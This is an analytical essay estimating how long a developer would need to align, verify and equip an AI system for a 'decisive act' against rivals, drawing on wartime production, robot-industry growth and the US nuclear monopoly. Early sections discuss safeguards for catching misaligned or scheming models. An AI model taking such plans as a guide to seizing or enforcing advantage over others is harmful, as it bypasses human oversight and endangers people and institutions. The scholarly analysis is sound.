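Developers already assess their models before release, and the length of those assessments is one of the few parts of this estimate that an analyst can observe. It should be measured from when the testers receive the version they will assess to when the developer approves it for release. Time spent testing earlier versions should be recorded separately.

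OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent much of the seven months before its release in March 2023 testing and revising it. In April 2025, testers told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had recently given them days to evaluate new models, down from months. The models had become more capable by then, so the shorter tests do not mean there was less to check.

These periods reflect how long a company chose to test a model it wanted to sell. They can also include delays that have little to do with testing, since a developer may hold back a model it has finished assessing, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. If an analyst knows only when training ended and when the model was released, the time between them is an upper limit on how long the finished model was tested.

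The time companies have spent testing models before release is better treated as a lower bound on the time needed before a decisive act. A company that finds a fault after release can usually add a safeguard, retrain the model or withdraw it. It can also leave some questions open at release and learn from how people use the model. A developer that entrusts a system with an irreversible act has to answer those questions beforehand. It also has to establish that the system will pursue the right aim without close supervision, which is a much stronger claim than that a chatbot is safe enough to sell.

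Better tools, or AIs that people have good reason to trust, could lower this bound by doing in a week what testers now do in a month. But a decisive act would still require more than the tests of a commercial model.

### The case for a few weeks

Some researchers think alignment need not be a long scientific project. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a strategy for early AGI that does not depend on solving alignment. Developers would put safeguards in place that let them notice when they have built or deployed a misaligned model, and then correct it. If the safeguards work, aligning the system would take a few rounds of finding and fixing faults, which might last weeks.

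This seems a reasonable approach to systems whose mistakes people can survive. It helps less with a decisive act, because the correction would have to come before the act begins. The developer also needs reason to think that its safeguards would catch a system capable of carrying out the act. The strategy is for early AGI, which may be considerably weaker than that.

One of Soares's readers made a related case for a practical "craft" of alignment without a complete theory. If the craft worked for roughly human-level AI, those AIs might help improve it in time to align the next, more capable generation. The reader thought that keeping alignment ahead of capability in this way would probably require developers to agree not to build AI more powerful than they know how to align, but a careless rival will not have signed such an agreement.

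Greenblatt's estimate of one month after the handover is the most optimistic from someone who has studied the schedule closely. He hopes that AIs about as capable as top human experts would improve their own alignment and judgement, so that people need only get them started well. On this view the first system can have flaws, as long as it is good enough to recognise and correct them and isn't scheming. A developer has to establish both before it can rely on the one-month estimate, which is why Greenblatt puts a few months of human work before the handover.

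Replying to readers of *AI 2040: Plan A*, one of its authors agreed that making AIs competent enough at philosophical questions might be very difficult and might not happen by default. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time. But in an 80,000 Hours interview about the scenario, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that the current course won't allow enough time.

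Even if the optimists are right about the methods, a developer would have to verify that before acting. Good luck with alignment would therefore shorten the alignment stage much more than the testing.

### Values for the estimate

The values below are judgements. They count from day zero and assume that verification follows alignment.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align | 2 months | 12 months | 8 years |
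| Verify | 1 month | 6 months | 2 years |
| Both | 3 months | 18 months | 10 years |

The low values are two months for alignment and one month for verification, which together match Greenblatt's "few months". The alignment value assumes that current methods also work on the new system and that AI does most of the remaining engineering. The verification value assumes that the system passes its first round of tests.

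In the middle case, the methods need substantial changes, and the developer has to start over on at least one important piece of work. Eighteen months for the two stages falls within the range of six months to two years that Yudkowsky's proposition gives as a minimum. The six months of verification allow for two rounds of testing with a repair between them, as in the earlier example.

The high value for alignment, eight years, assumes that somebody has to find a new theory first. It could take longer, and Soares would not be surprised if it did. Two years of verification would allow four trials of four and a half months each, with two months of repairs after each of the first three. The total of ten years matches the decade in Greenblatt's Plan A, although nobody has shown that a decade would be enough.

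Lowering the middle values just because the low case is easy to imagine would be a mistake. Yudkowsky recalls an experiment in which students' estimates for the average case were indistinguishable from those for the best case, and the real outcome was usually slightly worse than their worst-case estimate. A team asked for its "most likely" time may likewise give the time for a project in which nothing goes wrong.

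The PERT formula is also a poor fit for these numbers. The three cases differ mainly in whether existing methods work, so an analyst should give each case its own probability. If the low case gets 30%, the middle case 50% and the high case 20%, the average is about 34 months. Most of that average comes from the high case, and none of the three cases has a duration close to it. With these weights, a developer has a 30% chance of finishing both stages in time with a one-year lead and an 80% chance with a two-year lead. These chances don't account for the time needed to build or carry out anything afterwards.

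## Estimating the time to build: what past crash programmes achieved

Besides a verified AI system, some acts would need data centres, sensors, machines or vehicles, perhaps thousands of them. Governments and companies have often tried to make large numbers of things quickly, sometimes with almost as much money and political support as they could use. Their results show how fast factories run by human engineers and workers can increase production.

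### A delay, then a ramp

A new plant produces nothing for a while, and then its output climbs. The delay is the time from the decision to build until the first usable unit leaves the plant. The ramp is the time from that unit until the plant reaches its target rate. If output doubles at a steady pace during the ramp, then

time = delay + doubling time × log₂(target rate / initial rate).

The logarithm is the number of doublings. A plant that starts at 10 machines a month and has to reach 80 needs three doublings (to 20, 40 and 80). With a delay of 12 months and a doubling time of four months, it reaches its target in month 24. Raising the target to 160 a month would add only four months, so misjudging the delay by a year matters much more than misjudging how much the act needs by a factor of two.

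An act may require a certain number of machines rather than a certain rate. The plant accumulates machines while its output is still growing, so the time to make *N* of them is

time = delay + doubling time × log₂(1 + 0.69*N* / (initial rate × doubling time)),

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The same plant would finish its 500th machine in about month 25.

### Willow Run, from farmland to a bomber an hour

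During the Second World War, the Ford Motor Company set out to build one B-24 heavy bomber an hour at a new plant at Willow Run, Michigan. Construction began in March 1941, according to SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*, and the first bomber left the line 18 months later, in September 1942. The Henry Ford museum's history *Willow Run Bomber Plant* lists 56 bombers for 1942, an average of 14 a month over the first four months of production. In April 1944, 19 months after the first bomber, the plant made 453, or one for every 63 minutes of working time.

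Getting from 14 a month to 453 takes five doublings, so the average doubling time was 3.8 months:

18 + 3.8 × 5 = 37 months.

With the same figures, the second formula gives about 1,340 bombers by the end of 1943. History of War's *Liberator Production Pool* puts the actual number at 1,315. (It also gives a different peak, 428 bombers in August 1944, which would make the ramp four months longer.)

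Growth was far from steady, however. Output rose from 37 bombers in January 1943 to 146 in April, doubling about every month and a half. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected 453 a month by early summer, but Ford needed another year. National output slowed in the same way. The official statistics in *Aircraft and Equipment* give these totals for American heavy bombers:

| Year | Heavy bombers | Doubling time since the year before |
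|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 61 | |
| 1941 | 318 | 5 months |
| 1942 | 2,615 | 4 months |
| 1943 | 9,524 | 6 months |
| 1944 | 15,173 | 18 months |

The slowdown in 1944 was partly deliberate, because the government was cutting its aircraft programmes by then. Even so, an analyst who measures the doubling time in the first few months of a ramp-up will probably underestimate how long it will take to reach the target.

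The 18-month delay also makes Willow Run look faster than it was. Most of its first bombers were out of date when they left the plant and were used for training. The first version Ford built in large numbers for combat appeared in late June 1943, 27 months after construction began. An estimate for a decisive act should count the time until the first unit that can do the job.

An estimate of the time to build should also include the time before construction. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, describes how procurement almost stopped in the summer of 1940. Seven weeks after Congress provided $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33. Manufacturers objected to a new limit on their profits and wanted better tax terms for new factories, and Congress did not settle the matter until October.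 None of the new combat-aircraft plants that the government authorised after June 1940 had produced a plane when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and none reached full production before 1943.

### Other programmes, split the same way

Liberty ships were simple cargo ships that American yards built during the same war. Operation Warp Speed was the US government's programme for Covid-19 vaccines. Mesquite, Texas, has a new plant for making the metal bodies of 155 mm artillery shells. Colossus is a data centre in Memphis owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Abilene is a Texas site that developers are building for OpenAI. Replicator was a Pentagon effort to field thousands of cheap drones and other uncrewed systems within two years.

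| Programme | Delay to first unit | Ramp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Run bombers | 18 months | 19 months, from 14 to 453 a month | One bomber an hour in April 1944 |
| Liberty ships | 9 months | 12 to 18 months, to about 100 a month | 2,710 ships by 1945 |
| Warp Speed vaccines | 7 months | 4½ months, to a total of 300 million doses | About three months late |
| US 155 mm shells | None at the old plants | 49 months, from 14,000 to 36,000 a month | 36% of the target, five months after the deadline |
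| Mesquite shell plant | More than 40 months | Not begun | No usable shell bodies by March 2026 |
| Ukrainian drones | Short, since workshops could start at once | About two years, from 10,000 to over 160,000 a month | More than 2 million a year |
| Colossus | 4 months | 3 months, from 100,000 chips to 200,000 | 200,000 chips in about seven months |
| Abilene data centre | 12 months | Another 12 months planned | First chips arrived in June 2025 |
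| Replicator | Less than 12 months | Unfinished at the deadline | Hundreds of systems instead of thousands |

The drone figures are the roughest. *DOD Replicator Initiative* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) cites estimates from the second year of the war that Ukraine used as many as 10,000 cheap uncrewed systems a month. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that Ukraine's output of FPV drones, which a pilot steers through an on-board camera, later passed 2 million a year. The difference is about four doublings, or one every six months if the increase took two years. But the earlier figure covers drones used, including imports, while the later one covers production.

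xAI says it took 122 days to build Colossus with its first 100,000 chips and 92 more to double the number of chips. These figures leave out the time Nvidia had already spent designing and making the chips. A developer that needed more chips than its suppliers could deliver would have to wait for them, however fast it built the data centre.

Whole industries tend to grow more slowly than a single successful plant. Denain and Rivière estimate that during the wartime mobilisation, American tank output grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year and fighter output by a factor of 2.8, so tank output doubled roughly every five and a half months and fighter output every eight. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, combined American and European shell output grew by a factor of only 1.7 a year, doubling every 16 months.

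### What the fast programmes had

Using existing factories saves the most time. In 1942, while the new aircraft plants were still starting up, American production relied on the enlarged older ones. British and French orders had paid for much of that enlargement before the United States began its own programme, and the official history estimates that those orders brought peak production forward by as much as a year. xAI put Colossus in an empty appliance factory instead of constructing a building. Denain and Rivière find that converting a car plant takes six to ten months in the United States, while a new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries. Building can be much faster in China, where Tesla's Shanghai plant was making trial cars eight months after work on the site began.

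A converted factory or an experienced manufacturer can still struggle with an unfamiliar product. Ford knew more about mass production than almost anybody, but *The Production Record*, the next chapter of the official history, says Ford started production later than most aircraft makers and needed more of their help than it had expected. The military also kept changing the B-24. Ford had designed its assembly line for a fixed product, so every change required slow, expensive work on the line.

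The Liberty ship programme avoided much of this trouble. The US Maritime Commission ordered 312 ships from nine yards between March and May 1941 and chose the design partly because it was easy to standardise and build, according to *Relative Efficiency*, a wartime comparison of the yards. Most of the 18 yards that eventually built the ships were new. According to MarineLink, builders put up many of these yards around ships already under construction.

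The first Liberty ships took about 250 days each to build, according to Naval Gazing (2021). By late 1943, the time from keel to delivery was about 30 days, according to teaching material from the University of Houston. Economists long explained this as learning from experience. Peter Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* used new records from one of the largest yards and found that much of the improvement coincided with extra equipment and lower quality. Some ships developed fractures serious enough to threaten their crews. A developer that copied the shipyards' pace might therefore get machines that fail during the act, and would have to allow time to replace them.

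The Mesquite plant shows the risk of choosing an unproven process. ProPublica found that the contractor, General Dynamics, could have copied the method its older plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania, already used. It chose a Turkish company's new metal-forming process, which seemed quicker because a production line was available immediately. That line had been designed for an older shell that uses different steel. The Army ordered three such lines in late 2022 without seeing one make the shell it wanted, and the plant opened in May 2024. Robots caught fire, presses misshaped nearly every shell, and General Dynamics missed eight deadlines on a project that has cost $533 million.

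Warp Speed is a partial exception, since regulators had never authorised a vaccine of the type that Pfizer and Moderna made. The government backed six different vaccines and paid for large-scale manufacturing before anyone knew which would work. It announced the programme in May 2020, and the first authorised doses left the factory that December.

Simple products also need fewer specialised tools and workers. Ukrainians could assemble drones in workshops from parts already on sale. American aircraft companies had to switch from craft to mass production, which let them hire people with little training, and employment in the industry rose about twentyfold in four years. Turnover was so high that in 1942 they had to hire 2,100 people for a net gain of 1,000. Finding managers was harder. The five largest airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees in 1938 to more than 100,000 in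 1943, and according to one study cited in the official history, the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on the expansion.

### One scarce input can hold up everything

Output can't exceed what the scarcest input allows. If suppliers can provide motors for 1,000 machines a month but sensors for only 200, a factory that can assemble 1,000 will make 200. An analyst therefore needs to estimate the delay and doubling time for each important input and for the final assembly plant, and should use whichever pair of estimates gives the latest date.

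In the early 1940s, American aircraft manufacturers were often short of machine tools, the equipment that cuts and shapes metal. The Martin company's bomber plant in Omaha was supposed to have all its tools by January 1942 but had only half. As that shortage eased, manufacturers began to blame a lack of aluminium. Government officials replied that the companies ordered badly and hoarded what they had. By 1943 the country had more factory space than it needed, but many plants were still far from full production.

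Modern shell-making has the same problem. The US Army spent $4.5 billion on 155 mm production between February 2022 and September 2025 (Vandiver, 2026). One plant makes a shell's metal body and another fills it with explosive. The Pentagon's inspector general found that metal bodies were limiting output (Army Times, 2026). A new filling plant in Kansas can handle 12,000 shells a month, but it can't help much until there are more bodies to fill. Explosives and propellants could be the next limit, since an Army official told Roaten that starting their production still took a long time (*Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*).

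Electricity is often the scarce input for data centres. The Memphis grid could not supply enough for Colossus at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines. If a developer's act required several much larger sites, obtaining turbines, transformers or grid connections might take longer than constructing the buildings.

### The programmes people forget

Famous crash programmes are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that worked. Even for a successful programme, the most quoted figure may not reflect its usual pace. One Liberty ship, the *Robert E. Peary*, went from keel to launch in less than five days, but Naval Gazing explains that this was a propaganda exercise that used an enormous amount of prefabrication. The fastest yard sustained a pace of 17 days.

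The American aircraft programme had its failures as well. A new plant in New Orleans, run by the boatbuilder Higgins, cost more than $23 million and delivered two transport planes before the war ended. The industry as a whole also fell behind schedule at the start. American and British officials planned for 12,899 military aircraft between July 1940 and March 1941, according to *Production Planning and Organization*, and factories made 6,933, or 54% of the plan.

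Replicator missed its target by more. The Pentagon unveiled the programme in August 2023 and promised thousands of systems by August 2025. It moved or obtained $500 million for the programme in the first two budget years, and some of the drones it chose were existing products. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that T.S. Allen, a former director of the programme, said his team had supplied hundreds by the summer of 2025 and had "thousands more on contract". The exact number is secret, but if "thousands" meant at least 2,000, the Pentagon had supplied less than half of what it promised, and perhaps only a tenth.

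Asia Times, summarising reporting by the Wall Street Journal, blames delays, rising costs and software trouble. Supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator had changed how the Pentagon buys new technology. That change may help a later programme but would not have helped anyone who needed the drones in August 2025.

A better way to choose cases is to include every plant in a programme, whatever happened to it. Four plants were supposed to supply metal bodies for American shells. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives their results in March 2026.

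| Plant | Monthly target | Monthly output |
|---|---|---|
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |

Only one of the four met its target. Studying Wilkes-Barre alone would make the schedule look realistic, and studying Mesquite alone would make the task look impossible.

Officials' forecasts were poor even close to the deadline. In June 2025, *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (Defense One, 2025) reported that the Army would probably reach 100,000 shells a month only a few months after its October target. The next month, an Army spokesman suggested spring 2026. *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo, 2025) pointed out that output had been stuck at 40,000 a month for nearly a year. The inspector general's figure for March 2026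 was 36,000. Output since 2022 has taken about three years to double, and at that pace the Army would reach its target in 2030.

Warp Speed also missed its first goal of 300 million doses by January 2021. Manufacturers had released about 64 million by the end of that month and did not reach 300 million until late April. Leaders often set such goals to make people hurry, so missing one is not necessarily a failure. But a developer that used its own target date to estimate the time to build would probably think it needed much less lead than it did.

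### Build times with existing factories and with new ones

The values below are judgements based on the programmes above, in months from the decision to build. They are based on the assumption that the first month's output is one-eighth of what the act requires, so output must double three times during the ramp.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Delay, existing factories | 4 | 8 | 12 |
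| **Total, existing factories** | **13** | **20** | **60** |
| Delay, new factories | 8 | 24 | 40 |
| **Total, new factories** | **17** | **36** | **88** |

The low values assume the pace of Colossus, plus the delay at Tesla's Shanghai plant for new factories. They also assume a proven design, plentiful inputs and almost no mistakes. The middle values use the typical time for converting a car plant or building a Western factory, followed by a ramp like Willow Run's. In the high case, output grows as slowly as American and European shell production did after 2022. The 40-month delay for new factories is how long Mesquite had gone without producing a usable shell body by March 2026, so it is not an upper limit. A new plant may also never work, which needs a separate probability.

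An act that needed only the initial production rate would skip the ramp-up and, with existing factories, take four months in the low case and eight in the middle case. Each further doubling of the rate would add three or four months in those cases and 16 months in the high case.

If building starts on day zero and runs alongside alignment and verification, new factories would determine when the act is ready, because their middle value is 36 months, against 18 months for alignment and verification together. With existing factories, the middle values are only two months apart, so a modest delay in either building or alignment and verification could determine the date.

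## Estimating the time to build with robots and automated factories

Those figures come from factories that people designed, ran and staffed. A developer able to attempt a decisive act would have AI that could do much of the design and management and, with enough robots, perhaps the manual work too. Researchers have estimated how fast production could then grow, but they disagree about how much of the work AI would take over.

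### Robot production with people still in charge

Denain and Rivière make the most cautious assumption. In their study for Epoch AI, robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, but ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers still make them, and the robots don't help build more robots. They first measured how fast production is growing and how much it has sped up in the past when demand rose suddenly. Then they worked out how long new factories would take to build and which parts would run short.

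| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The average doubling time is about three years, or under two without the robotic arms. Denain and Rivière don't rely on the humanoid trend, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

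One way to estimate the effect of sudden demand is to compare yearly growth before and after past shocks. Soviet tank production, for example, grew by a factor of 1.32 a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 1.91 afterwards. In the most comparable cases, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. After a similar shock today, production of four-legged robots would double every five to eight months, and production of robot arms, drones and wheeled robots every 10 to 16 months. Starting an industry from almost nothing takes longer. Building the American synthetic rubber industry took four years, even with wartime urgency and enormous government spending.

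Output could not rise far above its present trend until new factories opened, which takes at least six to nine months even in China. The part most likely to run short is the high-precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal ones a year. A fairly simple humanoid needs six of the first kind and four of the second, so both supplies run out at the same number of robots:

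3,000,000 / 6 = 2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

That is about 30 times the number made in 2025, and it leaves no reducers for anybody else. But Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could increase reducer output 10- to 30-fold, which would raise the limit, although robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers each.

If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume production starts at about 200,000 a year, so reaching the plausible range would require output to double every six to eight months for three years, roughly as fast as American tank and fighter production grew in wartime.

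Production has grown quickly since the study. Makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter alone, Infox.ru (2026) reported in December. Other counts for the first half are higher. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Gasgoo, 2026), and an industry report cited in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives a figure of more than 40,000 for China alone.

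By Counterpoint's count, third-quarter output ran at about 64,000 robots a year, so the reducer limit is now only about eight times current output. If output keeps doubling every six months and a shortage of reducers doesn't slow it first, it will reach 500,000 a year in early 2028. Only 13% of the first-half total went to manufacturing, and 5% to warehousing and logistics.

### From better-directed workers to robots that build robots

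In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider what happens if AI takes over the management of physical work and later the work itself. They call the paper a rough research note and divide the process into three stages.

In the first stage, people still do the manual work, but AI directs them. A worker might wear a phone whose camera lets the AI watch and give advice, while other AIs redesign the factory's processes. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one, so Davidson and Hadshar expect direction by AI to double output per worker. They expect better organisation to triple output, because top firms are about three times as productive as average ones. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could also double the number of manual workers. Together these gains come to

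2 × 3 × 2 = 12,

which they round down to about 10. In a summary of the paper they say this could happen "within a few years".

Multiplying the factors seems to overstate the gain. Some top firms are ahead because they already employ the best workers or own better machines, so the first two factors may partly overlap. Extra workers also add little in a factory whose machines are already busy. But even if the tenfold gain is right, achieving it in three years would mean doubling output every 11 months.

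In the second stage, robots do the manual work, including making more robots. A network of factories makes the parts, the robots and eventually more factories, so no single machine has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways that the stock of robots and other machines could at first double in about a year.

Their preferred calculation compares what American manufacturing produces with what it owns. In 2022 the sector added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much as it owns. They think better control by AI could make this two to four times faster, reducing the time to between six months and a year. They leave out the cost of human labour, but expect round-the-clock operation to more than make up for this omission.

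The other calculation assumes a humanoid robot costs $100,000. If it works day and night and is twice as productive as an average worker, it does about $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. Building new factories would lengthen the payback time to between one and two years, but AI would also remove the cost of the human thinking that now goes into making a robot. Davidson and Hadshar again estimate about a year or less.

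Both calculations assume that physical technology stays as it is today, but that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. The one-year doubling can't begin until AI has that level of control. The paper's estimate is also less certain than the headline figure suggests, since its appendix says in one place that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently.

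In the third stage, very small machines would do the building, because small things can copy themselves faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore think doubling might eventually take days or weeks.

### An economy that makes its own machines

A factory can earn back its cost in a year before a second one has been built, because somebody still has to make the steel, electronics and tools in the right proportions. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, included those proportions in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026).

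Binder used the US government's input-output tables, which list what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, together with data on how much equipment each sector needs and how fast it wears out. He then calculated the fastest rate at which all the sectors could grow together if the economy reinvested everything. For each product, the following has to hold:

yearly output = amount used up in making other products + replacements for worn-out equipment + growth rate × stock in use as equipment.

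A hypothetical automated economy has two sectors, one producing materials and the other building machines. Both use the same kind of machine. In the materials sector, each machine produces 20 tonnes a year. In the building sector, each machine builds two new machines a year, and each new machine takes 15 tonnes of materials. One machine in ten wears out every year.

Suppose the economy has 100 machines and puts 60 of them to work on materials. They produce 1,200 tonnes a year. The other 40 build 80 machines, which uses up exactly 1,200 tonnes. Ten machines wear out, so the stock is growing by 70% a year. New machines start work at once and add to the growth, so the doubling time is

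0.69 / 0.70 = about one year.

Any other split is slower. If each sector has 50 machines, there are only enough materials for 67 new ones a year, and growth falls to 57%. If 70 machines produce materials, the remaining 30 can build only 60, and growth falls to 50%. Growth would also be slower if every new machine took six months to install, which would raise the doubling time from 12 months to 16.

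Binder did the same calculation for the real economy and added such complications one at a time. The doubling times below are in months, and each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| | Plants used as they are now | Wartime round-the-clock running | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 16 | 12 | 7 |
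| New equipment and buildings take time to install | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the second and third columns. A similar calculation for 18 rich countries gave doubling times of 12 to 22 months, except for two countries with unreliable data. Binder assumes each robot body costs $30,000. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he expects, the figure in the second row rises from 11 months to 18.

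The largest qualification is that the first doublings take longer, because the economy starts out producing too little machinery. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output but would make up 17% in an economy set up to grow as fast as possible. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

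### How much growth fits inside a lead

A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings and a hundredfold increase takes 6.6.

| Doubling time | Output after nine months | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 year | 1.7 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 2 years | 1.3 times | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |

A developer with a nine-month lead could therefore expand an automated economy by about 70% before its rival caught up. A tenfold expansion in that time would require a doubling time of 2.7 months. These estimates are optimistic for the developer, because they assume that robots can do all the work from the start and that the slow early doublings are over.

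Whole economies now take decades to double, so a doubling time of one year would be extraordinary. It is still slower than Willow Run's average of 3.8 months, because a bomber plant could draw workers, metal and machine tools from the rest of the country. An economy in which everything has to grow together has no such outside supply. Binder's figure is therefore the right one for an act that needs a new industrial base, but it is far too slow for an act that needs only one product.

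### Acts that need only one product

An act might need only a few thousand machines. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, the world ships 10,000 humanoids in less than two months. If shipments keep doubling every six months, the next 100,000 would take ten months and the next million would take 27 months, or about 34 months if reducer makers never expanded. Drones are already in mass production, and the world makes a million of them in less than a month.

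These figures assume that the developer can buy everything the world makes, and that the act can use machines already on sale. An American developer would have particular trouble buying humanoids, since China makes 78% of them by IDC's count. Orders on that scale would also be hard to hide from a rival.

If the act needs an unfamiliar machine, the developer could convert existing factories. A very capable AI would probably avoid some of the mistakes that delayed Ford and General Dynamics. The conversion would still have to wait for tools to arrive, and a developer that doesn't own the factories would first have to persuade or pay their owners.

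Forethought's later stages look more promising for a developer in a hurry, if production can really double in weeks. But it takes time to get there. Forethought uses past learning curves to estimate that the stock of robots will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Starting from a one-year doubling time, the growth rate has to double four times before the stock doubles every three weeks or so. If each step takes three doublings of the stock, the wait is

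36 + 18 + 9 + 4.5 = 67.5 months,

or more than five years. With one doubling per step it is just under two years, and with five it is more than nine.

Davidson and Hadshar consider it possible that AI could invent the faster technology before any industrial expansion. One reader who commented on *The Industrial Explosion* doubted that learning curves measured on people would apply to a superintelligence. Another pointed out that a factory running on solar panels must first recover the energy used to make them, which limits how fast it can copy itself with present technology. Inventing something better may also require experiments, and Davidson and Hadshar expect some kinds of progress to wait until more physical equipment exists. If a developer's plan depends on inventing the technology first, its estimate should separately account for how long the invention would take and how likely it is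 to fail.

### Regulation, materials and supply chains

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) argues that regulation could hold back explosive growth, but generally only if countries coordinated on it for a long time. Binder also doubts that governments would keep blocking the robots, because any country that allowed them would become much richer than its neighbours. He thinks slow adoption matters little too, because a delay of a few years is small compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

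Those are good answers to whether the growth will ever happen, but they don't help a developer with a nine-month lead. A six-month wait for a permit would use up two-thirds of that lead, even though it would barely change a forecast for 2050.

Materials are less of a problem over so short a period. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown several times larger. Replacing fossil fuels at today's costs would then push the doubling time closer to two years, but an act that needs only one or two doublings would finish before that mattered much.

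Supply chains are a more serious difficulty. Replying to a reader as djbinder, Binder doubted that computer chips would hold up growth, but he accepted that one of his larger sectors could hide a bottleneck. Reducers could be one such bottleneck, since a table with 398 sectors can't show a shortage of a single type of gearbox. Tasks that robots can't do are a milder version of the same problem. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder calculates that production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, although existing workers would have to move and retrain.

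All this assumes that the automated economy gets started. The person who cross-posted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder showed that such growth is possible but said very little about how likely it is. A developer would want to know how likely it is before relying on it.

### Values for the estimate

For an act that needs a new industrial base ten times the size of the existing one, reasonable estimates of the build time are 20 months in the low case, 40 in the middle case and 80 in the high case, measured from the point when robots can do nearly all the physical work. These estimates assume doubling times of six months, one year and two years, respectively.

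For an act that needs the output of a few factories, the build times from past crash programmes remain the better guide. With existing factories, these are 13 months in the low case and 20 months in the middle case. Good management by AI is a reason to expect a time closer to 13 months, but nobody has yet measured how much time it saves in a real factory. Only an act that can use machines already in mass production, or needs no machines at all, could plausibly finish building within a few months.

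## Estimating the time to carry out the act and enforce the result

Once the developer has a system it trusts and everything the act needs, the act itself may be quick. One carried out entirely in software might take days, and one that needs machines in many places might take weeks or months. But the clock keeps running until enforcement works, which means that the developer would notice a rival restarting and stop it in time:

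time to notice + time to stop < time the rival needs to restart.

Suppose the act leaves rivals needing 12 months to rebuild, and inspectors would take three months to notice a new project and two more to shut it down. Enforcement would then work, except against a rival that kept a hidden data centre and could rebuild in two months. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran reasoned this way. They wanted Iran to need about a year to make enough uranium for one bomb, instead of two or three months, so that other governments would have time to respond.

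### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The United States did not stop the Soviet programme in those 49 months. This may be because its lead was too short, its weapon was too weak, or its government was unwilling.

The weapon was certainly weaker than most people supposed at the time. The government later declassified the size of its stockpile:

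| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

In the early years, the military could do less with its bombs than even these numbers suggest. The military stored the bombs in parts, a trained team needed about two days to assemble one, and in 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. Planners also had poor maps of the Soviet interior and little idea where its nuclear plants were.

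In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon reported on what a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would achieve. The plan called for 133 bombs, and the committee assumed that the attack would go as intended. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. It did not expect surrender, and it thought Soviet armies could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East. (It still favoured using the bomb early in a war, because nothing else could do so much damage so fast.)

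The United States had only 50 bombs at the 1948 count, so it cannot have had 133 until late in the monopoly, and perhaps not before the Soviet test. Building enough bombs for this one plan therefore took most or all of the four years, and left at best some months for an attack that the military's own committee thought would not be decisive.

However, the stockpile was small partly by choice. Many scientists left the weapons laboratory after the war, and in 1946 operators shut down one of the three plutonium reactors to preserve it. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947. A government determined to prevent a Soviet bomb would presumably have acted differently.

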